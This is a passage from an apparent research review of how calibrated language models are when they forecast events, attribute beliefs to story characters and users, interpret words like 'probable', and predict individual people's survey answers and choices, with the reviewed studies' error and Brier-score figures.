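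That conclusion probably rests on a mismatch between the probability that was requested and the one the model gave. GPT-5.2 was supposed to give the probability of "yes", but it seems to have given its confidence in its own answer instead, since it answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. If it answered "no" with 90% confidence, this was scored as a 90% forecast of "yes", so a correct answer counted as a large error. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi seem to have done the same on some questions, while Opus 4.5 largely avoided it.

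Nel also reports each model's average confidence in the answer it chose, which avoids the problem. Subtracting accuracy from this average gives overconfidence of 4.5 points for Opus 4.5, 15 points for GPT-5.2 and 16 points for Qwen3. All five models were overconfident, but the gaps are much smaller than the headline figures.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which also uses Kalshi questions but gives the models news reports and current market prices. Prophet Arena covers 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.042 and a Brier score of 0.184. The market prices had an ECE of 0.069 and a Brier score of 0.187, so GPT-5 was slightly better calibrated than the market and about as accurate. Since the models could see the prices, their good calibration may partly reflect the traders' judgment.

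GPT-5's ECE is as low as the trivia results, but its Brier score is much worse than the 0.04 to 0.05 that Meyer and colleagues found. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, show why this can happen. They gave models only the text of questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

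Calibration error here is the average squared gap between forecasts and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall rate of "yes". On about 1,500 questions settled after June 2025, Claude Opus had a calibration error of 0.012 and a resolution of 0.034, and the uncertainty was 0.215, for a total score of 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193.

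Calibration error therefore contributed very little to the score. The typical gap between forecast and frequency was around 11 percentage points, the square root of 0.012. Most of the score came from the difficulty of predicting which events would happen. Unpredictability limits how low the Brier score can go for events, as it does for people's choices, but not for trivia.

### Cancer trials

Models can also be too pessimistic. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) asked four models for the probability that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. The actual completion rate was 75%, but every model's average forecast was lower, ranging from 66% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 71% for GPT-5.5.

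A model that predicts completion too rarely can still be overconfident. Suppose it gives each trial in a group a 20% chance of completion, and 35% of them finish. The model was 80% confident that each trial would not finish, but only 65% of them didn't.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.064, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash at 0.083 and Claude at 0.096. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an ECE of 0.219 because it answered exactly 0% or 100% on 85% of trials. Its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.185 it would have got by answering 75% on every trial. A standard statistical correction, fitted on half the trials and applied to the other half, cut its ECE to 0.024.

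Most of the trials had ended before the models' training did, and the models often recognised them, so these were not really forecasts of unknown events. Given only a trial's design, Claude produced its exact eight-digit registry number 69% of the time. The models' recall was also biased towards failure. Of the trials that a model recalled as having stopped early, between 30% and 53% had been completed, which may help explain the pessimistic forecasts.

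The trial records revealed some outcomes as well, because the enrolment figure for a stopped trial includes only the patients who joined before it stopped. Removing that figure barely changed the ECE of three models, but raised DeepSeek's to 0.251. Fezzi also tested the models on 136 trials whose outcomes became official after GPT-5.5's training ended. The models were much worse at ranking these trials by chance of completion, but Fezzi does not report calibration on these trials.

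### Which baseline to use

The table gives the range of ECE across models for each kind of question.

| Questions | Models | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, 91–92% right | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Yes-or-no trivia, 69–86% right | 11 models from 2024–25 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Logic puzzles, 29–97% right | The same 11 | 0.01–0.57 |
| Age at death, 48–55% right | The same 11 | 0.03–0.27 |
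| Events, with news and market prices | Five models from 2025 | 0.04–0.07 |
| Events, question and rules only | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 |
| Cancer trials | Four models from 2026 | 0.06–0.25 |

Models can do even worse when they predict their own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems the researchers kept, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only 10%, for an ECE of 0.513. Because the list left out every problem the model rated below 50%, it could include problems the model was overconfident about but none it had wrongly dismissed. This result is a poor baseline for calibration on claims about the outside world.

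Which figure from the table is a fair baseline for a claim about people depends on the kind of claim. When a story settles what a character believes, the best comparison is with factual questions of similar difficulty. Predicting whether Maria will take the job is more like forecasting an event, because chance limits accuracy in both cases. An ECE of 0.15 for such predictions would be poor compared with easy trivia, but ordinary for event forecasts.

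## Can models tell what someone believes, and how firmly?

Recent models can usually work out what a character in a short story believes, even when the belief is false. They are much worse at judging how strongly a real person believes something. Most studies record only whether the model's answer was right, so there is little evidence about whether its confidence is calibrated. The most detailed evidence covers one model, whose most confident answers were reliable on most sets of questions but often wrong on two.

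A model can make three different mistakes about someone's belief. For example, Sally leaves her sandwich on the table, and Anne moves it under the couch while Sally is away. The model can get Sally's belief wrong, by answering that she thinks the sandwich is under the couch. It can get the strength of her belief wrong, by treating her as certain that the sandwich is on the table when she half suspects that Anne moved it. The third mistake, and the only one that is a failure of calibration, is misplaced confidence in its own answers, such as being 99% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time.

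### Why the story settles the answer

To work out where Sally will look, a reader needs to know where she last saw the sandwich, whether she saw Anne move it, and whether anyone told her about the move. The story covers the first two, and the reader assumes nobody told her because the story doesn't mention it. Any reading comprehension question relies on the same kind of assumption. The answer doesn't depend on Sally's personality or on chance.

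In the tests described in the previous section, GPT-4o and o3 were underconfident about reading comprehension. If questions about beliefs in stories were just another kind of reading comprehension, we might expect underconfidence about those questions too.

Small changes to the story show what a model has to keep track of. Anne might move the sandwich under the couch or into the fridge, while Sally is watching or out of the room. The table shows where Sally will think the sandwich is in each case.

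| | Sally is out | Sally watches |
|---|---|---|
| Anne moves it under the couch | On the table | Under the couch |
| Anne moves it into the fridge | On the table | In the fridge |

For *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 50 sets of stories with this design. For every version, they asked GPT-4o where the object really was and where the character thought it was. GPT-4o was right every time about the object, but only 57% of the time about the character's belief. Always giving the object's real location would have scored 50%. GPT-4o got all four versions right in only 3 of the 50 sets.

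This is an unusually clean comparison of a fact with a belief, because both questions are about the same object in the same story. But it compares accuracy, not calibration. In the paper's subtitle, "calibration" means adjusting how much weight each piece of evidence gets. Liao and colleagues say the resulting scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities.

The researchers fixed most of the errors with a system that keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done. With this record, GPT-4o got 98.5% of the belief questions right. Without the record but with the rest of the system, GPT-4o was right every time the character had seen the object being moved, but only 22% of the time when the character had not. All 78 of its wrong answers about unseen moves gave the object's real location, so it was apparently using information that the character didn't have.

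Leakage can also be less direct. Liao and colleagues examined 121 questions from existing tests that the model got right with the record and wrong without it. In 76 of them, the error fitted the pattern of using information the character did not have, but the model simply assumed the character knew the real situation in only 22. More often, it explained what someone had done using an event the character knew nothing about.

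Newer models need less help. On MMToM-QA, a test that combines written descriptions with videos of people searching a house, GPT-4o got 56% of the questions about beliefs right without the system, while GPT-5.4 got 98%, about the same as people. However, GPT-5.4 got only 50% of the questions about people's goals right, which is no better than guessing because each question had two options. People got 89% of those questions right.

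### What false-belief tests leave out

Psychologists designed these stories for young children, who typically begin to pass them at around age four. The best known are the Sally-Anne test and the Smarties test, in which a child finds pencils in a tube labelled as sweets and then has to say what someone else would expect to find in it. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) found that most work on theory of mind in language models had used versions of these two tests.

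Newer benchmarks, or sets of test questions, are broader. FANToM tests whether models can track what people in a conversation know when some of them have missed part of it, and ToMBench covers many kinds of social reasoning. Both grade answers as right or wrong. The review by Sarıtaş and colleagues lists the usual scoring methods for such tests, none of which measures calibration.

One of those scores, joint accuracy, gives a model credit for a story only if it answers every question about it correctly. This helps show whether the model followed the story or got some of the questions right by luck. On the 50 sets of stories, GPT-4o answered 57% of single questions correctly but got everything right in 6% of the sets.

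Models have often been less accurate about beliefs than about facts. Sarıtaş and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-3 correctly answered 55% to 60% of questions about characters' mental states, but 90% to 100% of factual questions from the same test. In *CogBattery* (2026), a more recent paper, models got 77% of false-belief questions right and people got 98%.

A high score can also come from familiarity with the test. After language models solved many false-belief tasks, Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them as a by-product of training. Tomer Ullman then showed that trivial changes to the tasks could make a model fail, such as making a container transparent so that anyone can see what is in it, whatever the label says. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of his 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't show how often a model fails.

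That is a fair point about accuracy, but it doesn't address confidence. A model that recognises a famous story may give the usual answer just as confidently when someone has changed a detail that reverses the correct answer. A test that records only right and wrong answers can't show whether the model's confidence falls when the story changes.

The tests also treat belief as all or nothing. A model can answer that Sally thinks the sandwich is on the table or that she doesn't, but not that she thinks it is probably there.

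### Confidence in the answer

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 11,117 questions from nine theory-of-mind benchmarks, including FANToM and ToMBench, and analysed the confidence of one of them, TypeSafe's Jev. Jev is a decision model, which means it picks from a list of possible answers and gives a probability for each, rather than writing text. It was right 73% of the time on average, slightly more often than any of the other 11 models.

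The researchers looked at the answers that Jev rated at least 90% likely to be correct. If Jev were calibrated, no more than about 10% of these answers would be wrong. The error rate was below 10% on seven of the nine benchmarks, but it was 29% on OpenToM and 35% on SimpleToM. Jev was therefore overconfident in these answers by at least 19 points on OpenToM and by about 25 points or more on SimpleToM.

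The hard-easy effect does not fully explain this. Jev was right about 60% of the time on each of OpenToM, SimpleToM and Hi-ToM, a test of beliefs about other people's beliefs. But none of its 33 highly confident answers on Hi-ToM were wrong. With so few answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 9%, but that is still far below the error rates for highly confident answers on the other two tests. Jev may have been more cautious on Hi-ToM because the questions have 15 possible answers, compared with two or three on the other tests.

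Jev's confidence gave some indication of which answers to trust on OpenToM, but very little on SimpleToM. When the researchers kept only the half of the answers in which Jev was most confident, the error rate fell from 40% to 23% on OpenToM, but only from 41% to 35% on SimpleToM.

SimpleToM may be difficult because it asks about more than belief. A story might describe a shopper who picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The questions ask whether the shopper is aware of this, what they will do next, and whether what they did was reasonable. A model could correctly answer that the shopper is unaware and still predict that they will complain to the staff, because the model has been told that the milk is sour. Like Jev, GPT-5.6 Luna struggled with SimpleToM. Although it is a much newer OpenAI model than GPT-4o, it got 50% of the questions right, which is what guessing would average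 with two options per question.

Chung and colleagues tested whether Jev would better predict what a character would do if reminded to consider what the character knew. On 200 new SimpleToM questions, Jev was right 65% of the time without a reminder. Its accuracy rose to 80.5% when the prompt included the question of whether the character was aware of the problem, without an answer, and to 88.5% when the prompt also included Jev's own answer to that question.

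This result may show that Jev can work out what people know but often doesn't use it, or the reminder may simply have pushed Jev towards the action of someone who is unaware. That action was always right in this test, because the correct answer to the question about awareness was "no" in every story. Jev's choices were exactly the same when the prompt said "no" every time.

Jev's probabilities measure its confidence in its own answers, so this study bears directly on calibration. It shows that a model can be badly overconfident about some questions about minds and not others. But it covers only one unusual model. It also has no matching set of factual questions, so it can't show that Jev is worse calibrated about minds than about facts.

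### When the mistaken person is the user

In a false-belief story, the model has to infer what the character thinks. Models can also fail when people say what they think, which should be easier. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on a set of questions called KaBLE. Some of the questions test whether a model can acknowledge a belief that someone has just stated.

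Suppose a user writes that they believe Sydney is the capital of Australia, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, even though the capital is Canberra, because the question is about what the user believes. The models confirmed that users held the beliefs they stated 92% of the time when those beliefs were true, but only 54% of the time when they were false.

The models did much better when the false belief was someone else's. When told that Mary believed something false and asked whether she believed it, they were right about 81% of the time. The logic is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how models treat users.

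Nature Asia's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a later version of the study, with results for 24 models. It separates models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, from older ones.

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely to acknowledge a user's belief if it was false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop in accuracy on another person's beliefs | 15.5% | 1.6% |

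Newer models had therefore almost stopped making this mistake about other people, but had barely improved with users.

According to Nature Asia, the models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief, which makes it doubtful that they had misunderstood what the user believed. A model has to recognise, at least in some sense, that someone has said something false in order to correct them. Developers train models to give users accurate information, and a model that has learned to correct mistakes may do so even when the user has asked a different question. The nearly perfect results for other people's beliefs also suggest that the models had not misunderstood the user.

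The failure still matters, because a doctor who uses a model to help with a patient's delusions needs it to represent those delusions accurately before it disputes them. But the KaBLE results are better evidence that models answer the wrong question than that they can't attribute false beliefs.

KaBLE measures whether a model attributes the right belief. It doesn't record how confident the model is, so we can't tell whether models that deny a user's stated belief do so with 55% confidence or 99%. The study includes no models released after 2025.

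### Turning "probably" into a number

People often use words such as "likely" or "doubtful" to say how firmly they believe something. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models understand these words as people do.

They first showed 94 people sentences in which a named person expressed a belief, such as "Maria believes it is probable that her train will be late." The participants estimated the probability from that person's point of view, in steps of 5 percentage points. The sentences used 14 expressions of probability, ranging from "almost certain" to phrases such as "very unlikely." The sentences were about things the participants could not know, so their own opinions were unlikely to affect their estimates.

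The researchers then gave the same task to ten models and scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number. If 30% of people read "probable" as 70%, a model that answered 70% would score 30. The table shows some of the results, along with the average distance from the mean human reading.

| | Agreement with people | Distance from mean reading |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common human answer | 27.6% | – |
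| Gemini | 25.4% | 4.1 points |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% | 4.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 5.6 points |
| An individual person, on average | 17.6% | 8.9 points |
| Gemma 2B | 8.1% | 20.2 points |

Seven of the ten models agreed with the typical human reading significantly better than individual people did. This doesn't mean they understood the speakers better, because always giving the most common answer earns the highest score, and the models' answers varied less than people's. Individual speakers may use "probable" in their own way, and there is no record of what these speakers meant because the researchers invented them.

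The results changed when the statements were about well-known facts. Suppose Maria believes it is probable that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and Tom believes it is probable that Sydney is. Both used the word "probable", so a reader should give their confidence about the same number. But the six models that had agreed best with people gave answers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. The gap depended on the wording. Belem and colleagues report 49.5 points for "possible" but about 6 for "uncertain".

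A small gap might be reasonable. People are more often sure of true things than of false ones, so a statement's truth is weak evidence of how sure the speaker is. But human participants showed a much smaller gap than the models on the same task. The models' own assessment of the statement seems to have influenced their estimate of the speaker's opinion.

The result held up in further tests. With 400 more statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models gave significantly lower numbers for false statements, by 6 to 17 points. Llama 3 70B, one of the models that had agreed best with people when the facts were unknown, had the largest gap. When the researchers used the full range of answers a model might give, instead of only its most likely one, the gap was about 11 points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4.

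This kind of leakage could distort ordinary writing tasks. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought a claim was "probable". When the claim was that human activity is the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination is a cause of autism, which is false, ChatGPT wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link".

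At least one of the two headlines would mislead a reader who wanted to know how sure the scientists were, though many editors would welcome the weaker one because it is less likely to spread a false claim. That defense doesn't apply to the numerical task, which asked explicitly about the speaker's view.

This study measures whether a model attributes the right strength of belief. The researchers did not ask how confident the models were in their estimates.

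### Judging how sure someone is from a conversation

People don't usually state how sure they are, so a listener has to guess from what they say and how they say it. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, tested eight language models on this task. Seven chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, read conversations and estimated a participant's confidence. The eighth, M2-BERT, converted the text into numbers for a statistical predictor.

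The conversations came from three collections. In CANDOR, pairs of strangers talked over video and then privately rated how much they liked each other. In CaSiNo, people bargained over camping supplies and rated their satisfaction with the deal. In MultiWOZ, people booked hotels and restaurants, and crowdworkers who read the conversations rated how satisfied the customer seemed.

None of these people gave a probability, so the researchers had to convert their ratings into probabilities. They changed the question from whether Tom likes Priya to whether he likes her more than would happen by chance, and based the probability on how high his rating was compared with others in the data. This is a weak point in the study, because someone can be certain that they like a person only moderately, but the conversion would treat their middling rating as uncertainty. The scores may therefore reflect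 how well models judge the strength of a feeling as much as how well they judge doubt.

The chat models' estimates were poor. On average, they missed the person's figure by 44.9 percentage points. Sicilia and Alikhani then used 100 conversations to fit a simple correction:

corrected estimate = α × original estimate + β

The formula uses the same α and β for every conversation and limits the result to between 0 and 1. This linear rescaling halved the average error, to 22.2 points.

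That sounds like a large improvement, but the models still could hardly tell confident people from unsure ones. The usual measure of this is the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the estimates) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 100%, and one that always guesses the average scores 0%. The original estimates scored −370%, so their squared error was 4.7 times that of always guessing the average. The rescaled estimates scored 1.5% on average and 7.5% at best. With about 800 conversations to fit the correction, the best score rose to 12.5%, but the average rose only to 2.1%.

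The correlation between the original estimates and the real figures was 0.14, so a straight-line rescaling could explain at most about 2% of the variance (0.14 squared). The rescaled estimates were about right on average but did little to distinguish one person from another.

Results also varied with the type of conversation. The table shows the variance explained after rescaling. For the smaller models, the figures use the average of ten repeated estimates, which generally helped.

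| Conversations | Who supplied the rating | Average of seven models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers on video (CANDOR) | The participants | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Bargaining (CaSiNo) | The participants | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Booking (MultiWOZ) | Crowdworkers | 4.2% | 6.8% |

The models did best when the ratings came from other readers instead of the people involved. A crowdworker judges a customer's satisfaction only from the text, as the model does. The participants in the other two collections knew how they felt and may have had reasons to hide it, such as politeness toward a stranger or the risk of a worse deal if they looked too pleased in a negotiation. The best results may therefore overstate how well models can judge what someone privately thinks.

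People also found the task hard. The strangers in CANDOR had guessed how much their partner liked them, and after the same kind of rescaling, these guesses explained only 2.7% of the variance. Their average error was 17.7 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they saw less than half of a typical transcript, while the strangers had taken part in the whole conversation. But it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how little people reveal, rather than from a weakness specific to language models.

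Sicilia and Alikhani also wanted to know whether models could spot when someone's confidence was mistaken. They define a person's false uncertainty as

false uncertainty = P − p

where P is the probability the person gives to something and p is its true probability. If Priya thinks there is an 80% chance that Tom likes her and the true figure is 50%, her false uncertainty is +30 points. If she thinks there is a 20% chance, it is −30 points.

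The idea comes from splitting a forecaster's expected Brier score into two parts:

expected Brier score = variance of the outcome + average of (P − p)²

The variance comes from chance, so no forecaster can avoid it. The rest is the forecaster's error, which false uncertainty measures for one person and one belief. A model that could estimate false uncertainty could use the estimate to decide when to reassure Priya and when to warn her, much as a model that recognises a false belief can correct it.

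Every chat model did worse than a constant guess at estimating the difference between Priya's probability and the true probability, with an average error of about 24 points. The researchers got each estimate by asking the model for both probabilities, rescaling them, and subtracting one from the other. A separate statistical predictor, trained on about 800 conversations, explained 0.3% of the variance on average and 1.4% at best.

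One reason may be that the errors add up. If a model overestimates Priya's confidence by 15 points and underestimates the true probability by 15 points, its estimate of her false uncertainty is off by 30 points. The model also has to keep its own view of Tom separate from Priya's, and the results on unseen moves and on "probable" show how easily a model's own view can affect its estimate of someone else's.

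## How calibrated are predictions of what one person will answer or choose?

Models can be well calibrated about individual people but often aren't. A small open model was overconfident by 20 percentage points when it predicted which comments news readers would like. Further training on other readers' reactions removed almost all of that overconfidence. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, gave fairly accurate probabilities for how individual Americans would answer a survey. Most other studies of models that imitate particular people report only accuracy, not calibration.

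### Likes on a news site

Schwager and colleagues studied likes and dislikes of comments on RTL.lu, the website of Luxembourg's main news broadcaster. For each prediction, a model was given 3 to 72 comments and one reader's reactions to them. It then had to predict that reader's reaction to a new comment, answering 1 for a like or 0 for a dislike. The test covered 13,759 reactions from 783 readers.

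Token probabilities are easy to use as confidence when the answer is a single digit. With longer answers, a model can split its probability between several wordings of the same answer, which makes it look less sure than it is. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of "1" and "0" to add up to 100%. If a model gave 0.54 to "1" and 0.18 to "0", its probability of a like was 0.54/0.72, or 75%.

The table compares the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Ministral 3, an open model, with a simple count of each reader's past likes. If a reader had liked 14 of 20 earlier comments, the count predicted a like with 70% confidence.

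| Predictor | Right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of past likes | 59.0% | 66% | 63% | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3B | 49.1% | 66% | 65% | 0.165 |
| Ministral 8B | 53.6% | 75% | 72% | 0.200 |
| Ministral 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 73% | 64% | 0.009 |
| Ministral 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 78% | 66% | 0.006 |

Before fine-tuning, the 8B model was about 74% confident on average and right 54% of the time. It was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so a user could not have used its confidence to spot the errors. Its Brier score of 0.294 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% confidence every time.

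The count of past likes was more accurate and better calibrated than both untrained models, but it is a weak benchmark. About 61% of all reactions were likes, so predicting a like every time would probably have been slightly more accurate than using the count. Both untrained models were less than 61% accurate even though their rankings were better than chance, which suggests that they predicted dislikes too often.

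For every ten extra reactions in the history, the 8B model's accuracy rose by about 2.5 points and its confidence fell by about 1 point. In Oskamp's experiment, by contrast, extra information raised people's confidence but hardly changed their accuracy.

An ECE of 0.200 is high but not unusual for questions this hard. Guesses about age at death, which were also right about half the time, had ECEs from 0.03 to 0.27.

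### Why fine-tuning helped

Schwager and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model, training it further on 57,185 reactions from 3,247 readers who were not in the test. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.200 to 0.006, and its confidence became a better guide to which answers were right.

This kind of training penalises a model according to the probability it gave to what the reader actually did. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose readers like a certain kind of comment 70% of the time, and the model predicts a like with probability p. The average penalty is

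−0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the model predicts a like with 70% probability, which is the real frequency here. It rises to 0.76 if the model predicts 90%. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the real frequencies. There was less reason to expect a match before training because, as Wagner and Abend argue, a model's token probabilities need not represent the odds of an outcome.

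Evidence that the remedy works comes from only one site. The researchers also split the data by reader rather than by comment, so the same comment could appear in both the training and test data. Some of the improvement may have come from learning which comments were popular.

The ECE after fine-tuning is lower than the 0.03 to 0.05 that recent models get on trivia. This doesn't mean models are better calibrated about people, because the trivia models had no special training for the test, and the trivia tests had only 99 questions, few enough for chance alone to produce gaps of that size.

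The results before fine-tuning may reflect the models' small size and the uncommon language more than the difficulty of predicting people. Luxembourgish has around 400,000 native speakers, varies in spelling and often mixes with German, French and English. The models also had to react to comments without seeing the articles being discussed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 69% of the time without fine-tuning, so readers were more predictable than the small models' results suggest. Its calibration is unknown because Google does not provide the token probabilities and the researchers did not ask the model to state a probability.

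### Imitating someone after a two-hour interview

Some researchers give a model much more information about a person and ask it to answer as that person would. The result is often called a digital twin. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later.

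The original simulations used GPT-4o, but the researchers later rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude received a person's interview, their answers to other survey questions, or both, and predicted that person's answers to 150 questions. For 200 people, the researchers also asked Claude for the probability of each possible answer, so this study measures calibration.

| What Claude knew | Right | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier skill score |
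|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and politics | 60.4% | 0.0001 | 0.062 | 0.03 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.0004 | 0.089 | 0.21 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.0014 | 0.102 | 0.28 |

As in the Polymarket study, calibration error (lower is better) and resolution (higher is better) are two parts of the Brier score. The Brier skill score compares Claude with a forecaster who gives everyone the same probabilities, taken from the whole sample's answers. A score of 0.28 means Claude's Brier score was 28% lower than this forecaster's.

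The square root of the calibration error gives a typical gap of 1 to 4 percentage points on the surveys, compared with about 11 points for Claude Opus on Polymarket. But the survey figures include the probabilities of answers Claude thought unlikely, which can hide overconfidence in its main prediction. Suppose a model gives 80% to one of five answers, and people choose that answer 70% of the time. If the model puts each of the other four 2.5 points too low, the average squared gap is 0.0025, so the typical gap is only 5 points, even though the model is overconfident by 10 points in its main prediction.

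Claude had the lowest calibration error when it knew least about the person. Its probabilities were then only slightly more informative than the sample's overall answers, so a model can be well calibrated about individuals without much insight into them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly reports that many models achieved a low average prediction error on personality tests by staying close to typical scores, without capturing what was distinctive about the person.

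Claude picked up individual differences when it had the interview and survey answers. Where its predictions differed from those it made knowing nothing about the person, the better-informed prediction was right 67% of the time, not far below its overall accuracy of about 73%. Dunning and colleagues found that people were especially overconfident when they expected someone to depart from the usual response. The study of Claude reports calibration only across all answers together, so it can't show whether Claude has the same weakness.

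Here too, the result depended heavily on how confidence was measured. When the researchers ran the interview simulation twice, Claude gave the same answer 96% of the time, but only 69% of its answers were right. Measured by agreement between runs, Claude's confidence would be about 27 points too high, even though its stated probabilities were well calibrated.

### Facts about a life, opinions and choices

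The survey covered facts and behaviour, such as a person's work, as well as opinions. Park and colleagues scored both kinds of prediction by agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the interview, Claude scored 0.46 on facts and behaviour and 0.28 on political attitudes. With only the survey answers, it scored 0.33 and 0.36. Whether Claude did better on facts than on opinions therefore depended on the information it had about the person.

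Some of these predictions required little inference. In their interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

Claude was much worse at predicting choices in economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, depending on the information it had. Predicting the average choice for every participant would have given an error of 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by only 0.21 on average, so more accurate predictions were possible.

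In the prisoner's dilemma, 64% of participants cooperated. Claude predicted cooperation for 98% of them when it had only demographics, and for 70% when it had the interview and survey answers. But the added information did not improve its predictions in the other games. The researchers suggest that interviews show the values people express better than they show how people act when money is at stake. They measured calibration only on the survey, so the good calibration there may not extend to choices.

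Fine-tuning did not solve this problem. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, survey answers and choices. It got 75.2% of the survey questions right, more than Claude. It also reduced the error in the games to 0.24, but it did so by predicting nearly the same choices for everyone.

### Twins with only an accuracy score

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans. They gave GPT-4.1-mini most of each person's answers and asked it to predict the rest, which came mainly from classic experiments on judgment. The model's predictions scored 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for the participants' own answers when they were asked the same questions again.

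These scores are not the share of answers that were right. On a numerical question, the score is

1 − |prediction − answer| / range of possible answers

A prediction of 4 therefore scores 75% when someone answered 5 on a five-point scale. This partial credit is why random guessing did so well. It also means the scores can't be compared directly with a model's confidence that its exact answer is right, and the study did not measure that confidence.

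The twins' answers often varied much less than those of the people they imitated. One question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine with a 5% risk of death. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did, so the twins must have been wrong about at least 41% of people.

That doesn't prove overconfidence. A model with no idea who would refuse should predict acceptance for everyone, because that would be right 55% of the time. Its recorded answers would be the same whether it was 55% confident in each prediction, which would be calibrated, or 95% confident, which would be overconfident.

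Newer models have not clearly improved on these results. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several on the same tasks, and their scores ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. On individual questions, the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was usually below 0.30. This study, too, measured accuracy but not calibration.

Twins can even reproduce the result of an experiment without predicting what each person will do. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each comparing answers to two versions of a question. The researchers subtracted each version's average from individual answers, then checked whether the twins could predict who would be above or below that average.

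The median correlation was 0.028, close to zero. In one experiment, describing the same options as gains or losses changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, but the correlation for individuals was only 0.003. The highest correlation in any of the 12 experiments was 0.26. Even at that level, adding the twins' predictions could at best improve the precision of the estimated effect as much as recruiting about 7% more people.

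### Accepting only confident answers

Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built a system in which an AI twin completes surveys for a paid online worker but leaves a question to the worker when its prediction is uncertain. GPT-4o learned about each of 88 workers from 25 demographic questions and three short surveys, then predicted their answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. The system accepted a prediction if its token probability was above 75%.

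It accepted 51% of the predictions. The workers then answered those questions without first seeing the twin's answers, so the researchers could check the predictions.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 88.8% | 0.97 points |
| Left to the worker | 51.0% | 1.47 points |

The confidence was useful, since the accepted predictions were closer to the workers' answers. Chan and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their averages show that the model was overconfident. If it had been calibrated, 11.2% of the accepted predictions would have been wrong. The largest possible error on a seven-point scale is 6 points, so the mean error would have been at most 0.112 × 6 = 0.67 points, but it was 0.97.

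At least 16% of the accepted predictions must therefore have been wrong, even if every error was as large as possible. The real figure was probably much higher. If the wrong predictions missed by 2 points on the answer scale on average, nearly half of the accepted predictions were wrong, and the model was overconfident by about 37 percentage points.

Many of those errors would be close to the person's actual answer, which may be acceptable in a survey where 5 and 6 mean almost the same thing. But a 75% threshold doesn't guarantee that three-quarters of the accepted answers are exactly right. Developers of a system like this should first measure how often its confident predictions match people's answers, then set the threshold based on the results.

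### How much a model already knows about people

Accuracy can also be a misleading guide to how much a model knows. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure this knowledge by a model's equivalent sample size. This is the number of people whose data an ordinary statistical method would need in order to predict as well as the language model:

N* = the smallest N for which error_N ≤ error_LLM

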